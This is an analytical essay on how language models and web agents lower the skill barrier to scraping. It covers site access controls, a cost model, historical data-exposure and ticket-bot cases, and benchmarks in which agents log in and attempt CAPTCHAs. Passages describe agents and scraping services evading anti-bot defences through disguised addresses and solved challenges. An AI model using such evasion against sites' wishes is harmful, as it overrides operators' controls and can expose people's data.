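# Web scraping by novices and by AI agents: what past circumvention of access controls predicts

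## How websites keep automated visitors out, and what skill has to do with it

Web scraping, the use of software to collect data from web pages, is nearly as old as the web. Search engines, price-comparison services, academic researchers and the companies that train language models rely on it. Many site operators object because automated visitors, or bots, use bandwidth and server time, bring in no advertising income, and copy content to places where its owner can't control how it is used. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, cite industry estimates that bots make up between 30% and 50% of all web traffic, with "bad bots" alone at about 14%.

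Operators respond with access controls, which are any measures they use to decide who or what may have a page, from logins to bot checks. A skill barrier also protects websites, because most people who might want their contents do not know how to extract them. It hinders novices, meaning people who can follow instructions and run a program but could not write or repair a scraper unaided. AI now weakens this barrier, because a language model can write the scraper or operate a browser itself on instructions in ordinary words. The effect on a site depends on how much of its protection came from the skill barrier.

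### One request, from the visitor to the site and back

Suppose someone sets a program to fetch one page from an online shop's catalogue.

A well-behaved program first checks robots.txt, a public file in which a website's operator asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages. The file blocks nothing by itself. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the current standard for the file, that crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) are "requested to honor" the file's rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". They also warn that naming a page in the file makes its existence public, and they advise operators who want real control to use a login.

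The program then contacts the server, which receives the visitor's network address before anything else. Address reputation is the practice of refusing or distrusting addresses that have a record of abuse or belong to data centres instead of homes. A rate limit caps how many requests one address or account may make in a given time.

Next the two machines set up an encrypted connection. The visitor's opening message lists the encryption methods its software supports. The list and its order vary between programs, so the server can often identify the software before it receives a request for any page. This is one form of fingerprinting, which means telling visitors apart by the technical traits of their connection and browser. The request itself includes a line of text, called the user agent, that names the software. A server can refuse requests that carry certain names, but any program can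 send a false one.

Before sending a page, the server may send code for the visitor's browser to run. The code can read the browser's version, fonts, plugins and screen size, which gives a second and more detailed fingerprint. It can also require proof of work, a calculation that takes a moment for one page but adds up to a lot of computing time over millions of pages. Or it can show a CAPTCHA, a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Newer CAPTCHAs often show no puzzle and instead assess the visitor's fingerprint and cursor movements. Most operators buy or borrow these checks from an anti-bot service, which scores visits and blocks or challenges those that look automated. Cloudflare, the best-known supplier, served 22.7% of all websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues quote.

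Some pages also require a login. The server sends them only to account holders, so the operator can trace everything a visitor takes to one account and close that account. An account holder can also let software use the account, with or without the site's agreement, which is called delegated access.

If the program gets through, it receives the page and picks out the prices. The only remaining control is the terms of service, the contract a site offers its visitors, which often forbids scraping. The operator can enforce it only afterwards, by closing the account or going to court after noticing a breach.

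Websites prohibit scraping in writing far more often than they block it technically. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) collected the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 of the most-visited English-language sites and found that 1,626 of them, or 86%, forbid scraping. That count is broad, since it includes sites that ban copying content and sites whose robots.txt file blocks only a single named AI crawler. On 1,024 sites the ban appeared only in the terms of service, so a program that checked only robots.txt would miss it. Only about 30% of the sites used a service that blocked the researchers' simple collection script. On the rest, the script could fetch at least the legal pages. Fetching a few pages slowly is easier than copying a catalogue, so this result is weak evidence of how those sites would handle heavy scraping. It does suggest that on most of these sites, no technical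 measure would stop someone who can write a short program from collecting a small amount of data.

### What each tool needs from its user

The simplest tool is a script that requests pages and reads the raw text it receives. It doesn't run the page's code, so it fails on sites that assemble their content in the browser and against any defence that sends code for the browser to run. Large-scale collectors favour it because it costs very little per page. Its user has to understand how a page is built, specify exactly where each item appears on it, and update those instructions whenever the site's design changes.

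Browser automation drives a real browser from a program, so pages load fully and most checks detect little difference from an ordinary visitor. The user must still write out every click and scroll in advance, and an unexpected pop-up or puzzle can stop the run. Installing an automation framework is also an obstacle. In *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026) left browser automation out of their test of what novices can do with language models because they considered the set-up too demanding for beginners.

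A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a task its user describes in ordinary words, perhaps with a correction or two. A local agent runs in the user's own browser, so its visits come from the user's home IP address. A cloud agent runs on a company's servers, and its visits come from data-centre addresses unless the company routes them through household connections. Some defences stop agents much better than others, but a few of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence in the test.

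A middle option is for a language model to write the script and the user to run it. This takes slightly more skill than using an agent. The novice Bhardwaj and colleagues have in mind can run a Python program, use a chatbot and open an account on a website, but has no deep knowledge of scraping tools and little time or money. The two uses of a model differ considerably in cost, because a model writes a script once, while an agent has to read every page.

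### The skill barrier and its rivals

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that scraping used to require technical knowledge, and that this barrier "served as a natural filter" that left large-scale extraction to developers with substantial expertise and resources. Someone who gets the expertise from an AI model still needs the resources, such as servers, network addresses and accounts.

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007), a law essay, offers a theory of why a barrier like this could last so long without anyone defending it. Surden argues that law, markets, social norms and the physical or technical state of the world all restrain people in the same way, by making some acts more burdensome. Some technical restraints are deliberate, like a fence or encryption. Others are "latent", meaning they are side effects of what is difficult at the time. Surden's example is the paper court file.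 Anyone could read one, including the bank details and social security numbers inside, but only by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and leafing through thousands of pages. That effort protected privacy much as a law would. When courts put searchable files online, the protection disappeared, even though no legislator had voted to remove it.

In these terms, a CAPTCHA is a fence, and the skill barrier is a latent restraint. Surden's account implies that a latent restraint can fail abruptly once a technology reduces the difficulty it depends on, and that people tend to notice they relied on it only after it has gone. The skill barrier kept out graduate students and tenants comparing rents as well as spammers and fraudsters, so losing it also has some benefits.

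All this assumes that skill was in fact the restraint that held. Four other explanations fit the same history.

Running cost is the cost of fetching each additional page, whether for computing, network addresses, solved challenges or model use. If large-scale scraping was rare because millions of pages are expensive to fetch, free programming help will not make it common.

When a website serves pages only to verified people or paying customers, programming skill does not help a visitor who has no account. A novice who has one may already have full access.

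People may also hold back because a site asks them to. Imperial and colleagues came close to isolating this effect in an experiment that required no skill. They showed paid participants 15 websites each, with a button that appeared to scrape the site, and asked them to decide whether to press it. Participants who received no legal information declined for 48.9% of the sites that forbid scraping, while a separate group declined for 38.9% of sites with no such ban. Most of the reluctance was therefore general unease, and the ten-point gap is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. The participants also had no use for the data and earned a flat $9 whatever they chose, so people who need the data may be less reluctant.

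The remaining possibility is that fear of the law deters scraping. In the same experiment, a warning that scraping might breach a contract or a computer-crime statute, with links to each site's rules, raised the share of refusals on forbidden sites to 65.1%. Surden distinguishes technical barriers, which prevent an act, from laws, which leave it possible but impose a penalty if someone notices and makes the effort to enforce the law.

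### A simple cost model

Since each of these restraints works largely by raising costs, one inequality can hold most of them. A person goes ahead with a scrape if

**value of the data > k + r·n + expected penalty**

where k is the one-off cost of skill (learning to write the scraper, or paying someone who can), r is the running cost per page and n is the number of pages. The expected penalty follows the economist Gary Becker, whose formula Surden uses: the chance of being caught and punished, multiplied by the size of the punishment.

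The skill barrier is k. Respect for rules can enter as an extra cost that reflects people's reluctance to do what a site has asked them not to do. Identity fits less neatly because it can cap n. If an operator allows each verified customer a hundred pages a day, no one can get more than that from one account, however much they spend on k or r.

The figures in the following table are invented, with the expected penalty set at zero. A hobbyist wants 500 pages that are worth $100 to them, and a firm wants 5 million pages.

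| Who and how | k | r | n | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, learning to write a script | $1,000 | $0.002 | 500 | $1,001 |
| Hobbyist, using an agent | $5 | $0.05 | 500 | $30 |
| Firm, own programmers | $20,000 | $0.002 | 5 million | $30,000 |
| Firm, AI writes the scraper | $2,000 | $0.002 | 5 million | $12,000 |
| Firm, agent fetches every page | negligible | $0.05 | 5 million | $250,000 |

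Without AI, the hobbyist gives up solely for lack of skill, since fetching the pages would have cost only one dollar. With an agent, each page costs 25 times as much, but the hobbyist goes ahead because there are only 500 pages. The firm could always pay for programmers, and AI saves it $18,000 on set-up, but having an agent read every page would be wasteful. On the hobbyist's figures, an agent is cheaper than a script up to about 20,700 pages, which is the difference in set-up cost (k) divided by the difference in cost per page (r).

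The invented figure of five cents a page is close to what one would expect from Imperial and colleagues' costs. They paid $7,815.90 for 333,756 model requests, or about 2.3 cents each, and an agent needs at least two requests to fetch a page and report on it. Other estimates vary widely. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) estimates the cost of using an agent to collect five details from each of 500 profiles. The agent consults the model 2,500 times, reading a page of 20,000 tokens (the word fragments by which models charge) each time, for an estimated $150, or 30 cents a profile. Reusing earlier results wherever possible reduces the total to about $15, or 3 cents a profile. The hobbyist's break-even point, 19 cents a page, falls within this range. They would give up at 30 cents a page, when the job costs $155, but not at 3 cents, when it costs $20.

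Agents are also slow. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared ways for agents to use online shops. Agents that browsed ordinary web pages took an average of 281 seconds and about 225,000 tokens per task, while those that used interfaces made for software took less than a minute. The tasks involved searching several shops, so a single page would take less time and fewer tokens.

Chundru proposes having the model work out the steps once, for less than ten cents, and letting ordinary software repeat them. In tests on long paginated listings, the model produced a usable set of steps in 46 of 50 attempts. Chundru works for an automation vendor, and the $150 and $15 are estimates, but the reasoning is sound, and the method would give the hobbyist both a low k and a low r. However, *Making Failure Safe* (2026) compares the two approaches on 80 real collection tasks and finds the prepared one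 less reliable. Two systems in which a model read the pages during each run used roughly 3,400 and 4,300 tokens per task and passed about 80% of the tasks. A configuration prepared in advance used no tokens during the run and finished in a third of the time, but passed only half the tasks. A novice who cannot repair the failures will often be better off paying for the model to read the pages on each run.

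### What the model predicts

The clearest prediction is that many new small extractors will appear. Each is nearly invisible, but 10,000 hobbyists requesting 500 pages apiece make 5 million requests, as many as the firm. Their requests come from 10,000 addresses, and no single hobbyist is an obvious target for a lawsuit. Each person would start abruptly, once scraping seemed worth the effort, but the operator would see a gradual increase because people value data differently and would start at different times.

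The model predicts that large extractors will pay less for set-up but otherwise change little. A firm that expects to earn $1 million from the data would scrape it whether set-up cost $30,000 or $12,000. The saving changes the decision only for firms that value the data at between $12,000 and $30,000. Large extractors are also likely to keep using scripts to fetch pages unless agents become about twenty times cheaper per page than the example assumes. Because sites change their layout, the set-up cost k is never quite a one-off, so cheap AI repairs would help a firm that monitors hundreds of sites more than the table suggests.

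Defences differ in which term they raise. An obstacle that takes know-how to get around adds to k, the term that AI shrinks. A requirement on each page, such as a computation, a solved challenge or a payment, adds to r. This burden falls almost entirely on the large extractor, since one extra cent per page costs the hobbyist $5 and the firm $50,000. Raising r enough to stop hobbyists who use agents would take an extra 14 cents a page, which ordinary readers would also notice if they had to pay it.

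The hobbyist's $1,000 is the weakest number in the example because it rests on the assumption that a person who cannot write a scraper must either learn how or hire a programmer at full price. If the hobbyist could already get those 500 pages for less than $100 with a ready-made tool or through a service, lack of skill was not the obstacle, and an agent makes much less difference than the table implies.

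## How people without the skill got the data before language models

Long before language models could write a scraper, a hobbyist who wanted 500 catalogue pages had cheaper options than spending $1,000 on learning to program. They could run a tool a programmer had already written, find a site that had left its data unprotected, or pay someone else to collect it. Each option still left some of the work to the user, and that work helps show what the skill barrier consisted of.

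### Ready-made tools

A scraper has to fetch a page, extract the wanted items, move to the next page, and handle pages that differ from what its author expected. Tool builders took over these tasks one after another, and the last was the hardest.

The earliest tools helped people who could already program. Beautiful Soup, a free Python library first released in 2004, turns the raw text of a web page into a structure that a program can search. Its users don't have to write code to parse the page's markup, but they still have to write the rest of the program. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (2026), a design study that reviews these tools, describes such libraries as powerful but says they require considerable programming expertise. As more sites began to assemble their pages in the visitor's browser, scripts built on these libraries often received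 a nearly empty page, and beginners had little way to tell why.

Software that records browser actions let people automate web tasks without writing code. The user does a task once while the software records the clicks and typing, and the software then repeats them in a real browser. Koala, an IBM research system from 2007, let office workers record and share web chores this way.

A recording describes one case, but a scrape covers hundreds of slightly different ones. *Multi-Modal End-User Programming of Web-Based Virtual Assistant Skills* (2020) gives the example of a user who looks for the best Italian restaurant on a page by clicking the first Italian entry in a list sorted by rating. The click alone doesn't show whether the user wants that particular restaurant, the top entry of any list, or the top Italian one. The paper's system, VASH, had users say the missing rule aloud, then turned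 the clicks and speech into a program in a language that users never saw. *WebRobot* (2022) also built programs interactively from users' demonstrations.

Non-programmers tended to get stuck on exceptions. *DiLogics* (2023) points out that earlier recording tools presented the finished program as a flow chart, a loop or code in a small special-purpose language, and left users to edit its logic by hand, which required the programming expertise the tools were supposed to make unnecessary. Users also may not know all the cases in advance. Someone who records how to copy a price from one product page may discover only at the 300th page that some products have two prices and others have none.

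Point-and-click extractors let a user mark an item on a page, then wrote the rule for finding it on similar pages. *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (2012), a survey of the field, gives DEiXTo as an example. It reports that most users of extraction systems were firms and data analysts, but that some were non-experts who occasionally needed web content. Browser extensions worked the same way inside the user's own browser, so their requests came from an ordinary browser at a home address. *WebRelate* (2017) applied the idea to spreadsheets. Users gave examples of the web data they wanted next to their own rows, and the software inferred how to fetch the rest.

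Companies sold polished versions of these tools. Before 2023, entry-level plans from point-and-click services such as Octoparse and ParseHub cost very roughly $75 to $200 a month, and both had limited free plans that could handle a few hundred simple pages. A hobbyist with 500 plain catalogue pages would therefore have needed an afternoon and perhaps one month's subscription, so the $1,000 in the earlier example is far too high for that job.

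The estimate is more plausible for repeated collection from many sites. When a redesign breaks an extraction rule, the user can easily repair it by clicking on the new layout, but first has to notice the failure, and a broken rule may return blanks or the wrong column without an error message. This is a serious problem for someone who wants prices from 30 shops every week, though it hardly matters to someone who collects a catalogue once.

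Knowing where a price appears on a page did not help novices if the site blocked their requests. Vendors responded by running scraping jobs on their own machines and selling access to changing network addresses, while other firms paid workers to solve CAPTCHAs. Novices could therefore often get past a block without the skill to do it themselves, as long as they kept paying for these services.

### Sites that nobody had looked at closely

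People needed no such help to get data from some sites, which had left it open and relied, usually without knowing it, on nobody looking for it. In three well-known cases people found such data, and the skill involved varied widely.

In June 2010 two men collected 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T, then the only supplier of mobile data for the tablet in the United States. The appeal judge Chagares (2014) explains in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* that the leak came from a feature meant to save customers typing. AT&T's server filled in the email address on the login page when it recognised the serial number of an iPad's SIM card, in effect accepting the number as proof of the user's identity.

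Daniel Spitler came across this while trying to register an iPad SIM card for use in another device. To get that far, he had decrypted the iPad's operating system and read its code, which a novice could not have done. Collecting the data was simpler. Spitler wrote a program that repeated the request for other serial numbers, Andrew Auernheimer helped refine it, and it ran for about three days.

AT&T closed the gap as soon as reporters contacted it. A jury convicted Auernheimer, and the trial court sentenced him to 41 months in prison. The court put the company's loss at $73,167, the cost of notifying customers. In April 2014 the appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had held the trial in the wrong state. The judges added in a footnote that no evidence at trial showed the program breaching a password or any other barrier in the site's code.

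In the appeal, the government also argued that the access was illegal partly because no ordinary user could have obtained the addresses, according to the defence's *Appellant's Amended Reply Brief* (Ekeland, Jaffe and colleagues, 2013). The government contrasted "skilled and determined" computer users with ordinary ones, such as "a typical judicial law clerk". The defence replied that expertise had nothing to do with permission. It compared AT&T's pages to a government website that gives each federal judge's biography a numbered address, which anyone may type in. The court never settled the point. If it had adopted the government's test, what counted as a crime would have changed whenever a new tool let ordinary users do what only specialists could do before.

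The Nova Scotia case required hardly any skill. In early March 2018 a 19-year-old in Halifax downloaded about 7,000 documents from the province's freedom-of-information website. Some of them were private, but the site delivered them to anyone who requested their URLs. The Government of Nova Scotia's *Privacy Breach of FOIPOP Website Information* (2018) reports that about 250 contained highly sensitive personal information, such as birth dates and social insurance numbers. Canadian Manufacturing's *Nova Scotia's information site back up after privacy concerns shut it down* gives a later count of 369. Officials learned of the flaw only a month after the download, when a provincial employee came across it through a typing error, as infonews.ca's *Halifax police make arrest in breach of N.S. freedom-of-information website* reports.

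Police searched the teenager's family home on April 11, arrested him and announced a charge of unauthorised use of a computer. On May 7 they closed the case, having found "no grounds to lay charges", according to rdnewsNOW's *Police drop privacy-breach case against Halifax teen* (2018). The search warrants, described in rdnewsNOW's *Search warrants released in breach of Nova Scotia freedom-of-information website* (2018), show that a civil servant had told police somebody "hacked" the site. The teenager's lawyer said he had used only simple, widely available software. Global News' *1,000 days and counting* found that people still could not file requests online 1,000 days after officials took the site down.

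In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon decided to stop hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. A programmer using the name donk_enby set out to archive its posts before it went offline. Gizmodo reported that she had captured about 99.9% of the content and was working through 1.1 million video addresses. The site did little to prevent one visitor from requesting everything in turn. The videos were the original files users had uploaded, and many still contained the coordinates where they were filmed. Reporters later used those coordinates to place Parler users inside the Capitol.

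Donk_enby was an experienced reverse engineer, someone who works out how software operates by taking it apart. Besides skill, the job required many machines and a great deal of storage. The archive exceeded 56 terabytes, which would take about 52 days to download over a single 100-megabit connection, and Parler had only days left online. Someone who knew how to fetch the videos but lacked those resources could have ended up with only a fraction of them.

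Across these cases, finding the opening sometimes took expertise, but collecting the data afterwards took much less. One person's discovery was enough to expose everyone in the database, so a skill barrier that stops 9,999 people in 10,000 may be of little use for a site like AT&T's. The cases are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because they became famous through publicity or an arrest, and people who kept quiet about similar finds would not appear in any record. The Halifax download went unnoticed for a month and might have stayed unnoticed if not for a typing error.

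### Skill for hire

The third option was to pay someone who already had the skill. In an early example, the student travel company Explorica wanted to undercut its competitor EF Cultural Travel, and hired a technology firm, Zefer, to build a scraper. The scraper sent 30,000 queries to EF's website and put the prices in a spreadsheet. Ekeland and colleagues recount that a former EF employee, by then at Explorica, also supplied information about the site's structure and tour codes. EF sued both companies, in one of the first of many lawsuits over scraping.

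A custom scraper suits a company with a budget. The larger change came when builders began to sell the same work to many customers. If a professional scraper costs $20,000 to build, as in the earlier example, 1,000 customers can share that cost for $20 each. Commercial scraping companies work this way, maintaining scrapers for popular sites and charging by the page, by the month or for a finished dataset. The customer never sees the code, and when a site changes its layout, the vendor repairs one scraper for everybody. Shared scrapers exist only where many people want the same data, though, so vendors have good reason to maintain one for Amazon but not for a small town's planning notices.

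The best-documented trade in hired automation involves concert tickets. Ticket bots buy tickets instead of copying data, so they aren't strictly scrapers, but they face many of the same controls. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) describes how brokers buy large volumes of tickets the moment they go on sale and resell them online at a higher price.

In an early large case, Wiseguy Tickets bought more than a million tickets from Ticketmaster and other sellers between 2002 and 2009, using a network of computers that posed as individual buyers. Its owners hired programmers in Bulgaria to build the system and sold most of the tickets to brokers, making about $25 million. The brokers benefited from the software without running or seeing it. Federal prosecutors charged the owners in 2010. That October a judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the indictment, in an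 opinion that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2013) later attached to a filing in Auernheimer's appeal. The owners pleaded guilty soon afterwards and received probation.

Bots remained common. The New York Attorney General's 2016 report on ticketing, *Obstructed View*, described a broker who bought 1,012 tickets to one U2 concert within a minute, despite a limit of four per customer. Bots made an existing shortage worse. The report also found that, for the most popular shows, sellers offered fewer than half of all tickets to the general public and kept the rest for presales and insiders.

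In December of that year, Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which bans getting around the technical measures that enforce ticket limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, first used it in 2021, when it accused three New York brokers of using automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The settlement set penalties of more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. When the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group, in August 2025, the National Consumers League noted that this was only the second enforcement of the Act in nearly ten years.

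Enforcement has since increased, and the newer cases suggest that large-scale ticket buying can require surprisingly little programming. Key Investment Group says it never used bots, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift's Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025). The FTC's complaint describes thousands of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland allowed the case to proceed because the Act does not apply only to bots, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

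Elite Events, a Georgia broker, relied heavily on hired people. The FTC alleged that it employed hundreds of agents, many of them abroad, who bought tickets through hundreds of accounts, thousands of card numbers and disguised network addresses. For one Metallica concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, Elite Events used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets, an average of fewer than four per account, so an individual account might not have looked unusual. The case ended in July 2026 (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). The settlement set a penalty of $10.7 million, but the firm and its owners had to pay only $300,000 because they could not afford more.

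The largest case so far began on October 15, 2026, when the Justice Department sued REPS & Co., a San Diego broker. *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the use of bots and thousands of accounts. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) adds that the firm allegedly used overseas workers and an internal document called the "Error Bible". The name suggests a troubleshooting guide. If so, REPS had turned scarce know-how into instructions that any worker, even a novice, could follow.

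Sneaker resellers built a similar trade around limited-edition shoes. Small teams of developers wrote bots that bought shoes online faster than a person could, and sold copies or subscriptions to customers, most of whom could not program. Developers often limited the number of copies because every additional user competed for the same few hundred pairs. The BOTS Act did not apply to this market because it covers only event tickets.

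### Did cheap skill raise the volume?

If lack of skill held people back, many new users should have appeared once the skill became easy to obtain. Scraping itself doesn't provide a clean test of this, because small jobs leave few traces and vendors have little reason to publish how many customers they have or how many pages they fetch.

Lawsuits in the ticket trade contain the largest buyers' accounts. Key Investment Group spent nearly $57 million on 379,776 tickets in 14 months, according to AJC (2025), the website of an Atlanta newspaper. Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers* puts its resale revenue at about $64 million. That leaves roughly $7 million, or $18 a ticket, before wages and other costs. REPS allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets. A firm that can spend tens of millions of dollars on tickets can also afford a programmer, so cheaper programming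 skill would have made little difference to how many it bought.

Resale value seems to have mattered far more. REPS made about $109 on each of the 7,624 Beyoncé tickets it allegedly bought for a single concert in Kansas City. But a broker loses money on a ticket that resells below face value, however good the bot is. The number of tickets also limits the trade, because two brokers can't buy the same seat, whereas any number of people can copy the same web page. The ticket trade is therefore a poor guide to how many people might scrape a site if scraping became easy.

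Access also depended on how firmly the seller enforced its own limits. According to the FTC's complaint, as described by the payments news site PYMNTS, Ticketmaster had identified Key Investment Group and other brokers with thousands of accounts by 2018, and it warned internally of "serious negative economic impact" if it tightened enforcement. The FTC has since sued Ticketmaster too, accusing it of enabling the brokers and profiting from them. A judge ruled that the company must face the case (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Its owner, Live Nation, responded in October 2026 that the agency was distorting the law and punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers had done (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). If the FTC is right, the brokers succeeded partly because Ticketmaster chose not to strengthen its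 controls.

Hired denial-of-service attacks are a better test of what happens when novices can buy skill. These attacks flood a website with traffic from many machines until the site stops responding. Launching one used to require technical knowledge and control over those machines. Services called booters now sell attacks by subscription, so the customer only has to name a target and pay.

Booters attracted many customers. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, analysed leaked and scraped data from three major booters and concluded that these services were responsible for hundreds of thousands of attacks. Many of the attacks were cheap to buy and were used for harassment or extortion. It is very unlikely that most of the customers would otherwise have learned to run an attack themselves, so in this case selling the skill almost certainly increased the number of attacks.

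Police have tried several times to shrink this market. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) compared attack traffic before and after the seizure and found that it fell only temporarily. One booter had registered a spare address six months earlier, and within three days of the seizure that address was among the world's million most-visited sites.

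A much larger international operation began in December 2022. Police seized sites, bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal, and posted warnings in the forums and chat channels that customers used. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. Visits to the returning sites were 80% to 90% lower than before, even though they looked much like the old ones. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures had little impact.

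These results fit a market of casual customers. Many apparently failed to follow their supplier to a new web address, which is much easier than learning to run an attack. If novices who want to scrape are similar, small differences in convenience could matter as much as skill. Many of them would then have been put off even by a free point-and-click tool that takes an afternoon to learn, but would use an agent that needs only a one-sentence request. The quick recovery in total attacks also suggests that removing a few suppliers has little effect while others remain.

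The comparison has limits. A booter rents out machines as well as knowledge, so we can't tell from its popularity which of these its customers lacked. Booters are also illegal, whereas many scraping companies operate openly, without the threat of police raids. Finally, the studies measure what happened when police removed suppliers, and a new technology that adds suppliers may not have the opposite effect.

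Buyers also need more from scraped data than from an attack. An attack succeeds once the target goes down, which the customer can easily see. Someone who pays for scraped prices needs the right price for every product, and needs it again next week, after the shop has redesigned its pages. Recorded clicks and point-and-click tools never fully automated the work of checking and repairing the results, and vendors were unlikely to do it for data that few other people wanted.

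## What novices can extract with language models

A language model can help with the checking and repair that users of earlier tools had to do themselves. It can write a scraper from a description, explain an error message, or find the price on a redesigned page without a new rule. In a January 2026 benchmark, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to measure how much this help benefits beginners by comparing scripts that a model helped to write with agents that did the whole job.

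### The benchmark

The researchers sorted 35 websites into five tiers. "Simple HTML" covers plain public pages such as Wikipedia and Goodreads. "Complex HTML" covers public pages with nested or changeable layouts, mostly news sites such as CNN and Reuters. "Simple authentication" sites, including Netflix and GitHub, ask for a username and password. "Complex authentication" sites, including Amazon and Ticketmaster, add a second check, in this experiment a code sent by email. The last tier consists of demonstration pages that show a CAPTCHA on every visit.

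A model drafted the scripts, which used either Beautiful Soup or Scrapy, a larger free framework that can also follow links. A tester ran the scripts and asked the model for corrections. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic with browsing tools, and Simular.ai, which operates a real browser. With these, the tester only typed instructions.

The researchers tested each tool three times on each site and counted a trial as successful if the output was complete and correct. They also timed the successful runs and graded the tester's effort as low (at most one retry), medium (two to four retries or some adjustment of the prompt) or high (five or more retries, heavy debugging or a lot of set-up). The table gives each success rate, with the effort grade in brackets.

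| Tier | Beautiful Soup script | Scrapy script | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simular.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple HTML | 0.93 (medium) | 0.82 (medium) | 1.00 (low) | 1.00 (low) |
| Complex HTML | 0.80 (medium) | 0.20 (medium) | 0.57 (medium) | 1.00 (low) |
| Simple authentication | not supported | not supported | 0.20 (high) | 0.63 (medium) |
| Complex authentication | not supported | not supported | 0.12 (high) | 0.70 (medium) |
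| CAPTCHA | not supported | not supported | 0.05 (high) | 0.10 (high) |

On simple pages the scripts finished in under two seconds, while the agents took 10 to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds a page, one agent would need almost three hours to scrape the hobbyist's 500 pages and more than three years to scrape the firm's 5 million.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend scripts for static pages because they are fast and nearly as reliable. For the other tiers, they write that agents "have made complex scraping accessible" to people with little skill.

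### Did the agents open protected sites to novices?

The researchers stood in for novices, using basic prompts and little tuning. They could recognize when a run had succeeded or gone wrong, which a real beginner might not be able to do. But a beginner who badly wanted the data might keep trying for days, while the benchmark allowed three trials.

The login results are the weakest support for the claim. The researchers gave the agents usernames and passwords for test accounts they had created. A run counted as a success if the agent logged in and found the account's profile name on the page. Anyone with a password can do that by hand without programming skill, so the step the test measured posed no skill barrier. The agents collected no data from behind the login. The test does show that an agent can sometimes log in on an account holder's behalf, which is delegated access.

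The emailed code made little difference. Simular.ai scored 0.70 on the sites that required it and 0.63 on those that didn't, a gap of about two runs in 30. This is unsurprising because the agent also had the password to the mailbox.

Even the perfect scores on open pages are weak evidence that the agents can extract data. The method section describes tools extracting article titles, prices and profile names, but the prompt in the appendix for both open tiers contains only instructions to load each site's home page, check for a familiar word or title, and record the result and the time. An agent that can open Wikipedia's home page may not be able to copy 500 entries from a catalogue correctly. If the scripts had to extract something, the comparison may also be unfair to them.

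The CAPTCHA tier used demonstration pages because real sites show challenges unpredictably, usually to visitors they have already flagged as suspicious. Both agents nearly always failed, although their instructions allowed up to 15 minutes. The exact scores are hard to interpret, because Claude's 0.05 doesn't match a simple success rate. The paper lists five such pages, so three trials on each would make 15 runs, and a single success would score 0.07.

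The "not supported" entries result largely from the benchmark's design. The researchers had ruled out browser automation as too hard for beginners to set up, so neither script tool ran a page's code. Scrapy can handle logins, but someone has to program each one. Agents did better than these two simple script tools, but the benchmark did not compare them with a script that drives a real browser. A model can also write such a script and guide a beginner through the installation.

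The effort grades also fit poorly with the abstract's claim of results from as little as one prompt, with fewer than five changes. Simular.ai met that standard on the login sites. Claude needed high effort on every protected tier, and Simular.ai needed it on CAPTCHAs. Claude's effort on complex pages is listed as medium in the table but low in the text.

The best-supported finding is that, with a few rounds of correction, a model wrote Beautiful Soup scripts that worked on most open pages. A beginner who can run a Python program no longer has to learn how a page is built, which removes most of the $1,000 skill cost for the hobbyist in the earlier example. These scripts do not help with sites that try to block them.

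### Newer models and real beginners

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and today's agents run on models several generations newer, so its low scores are poor evidence about current agents. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, describes tests that the consultancy Merj began in November 2025, and warns that an agent may now succeed at a task it failed in December, while a new model may fail in a new way. However, Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported in September that agents still fell short when they browsed on their own.

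Newer tests of extraction itself give better results than the benchmark's weaker agent, with a pass rate of about 80% in *Making Failure Safe*. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) covers everyday use, with 93,695 examples condensed from 9 million logged events in a scraping library whose users describe what they want in ordinary words. Failures rose sharply once users asked for many fields or for fields nested inside one another.

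In a pilot for the same dataset, a model rated the quality of 1,000 examples. After the results were weighted to match the whole dataset, 53.4% fell in the top tier and 11.4% were bad enough to reject. If the same share of the hobbyist's catalogue were bad enough to reject, that would be 57 of the 500 rows, with nothing to mark which ones. The logs do not record users' skill levels, but each example includes a schema, a formal description of the fields, which suggests that many users were comfortable with code.

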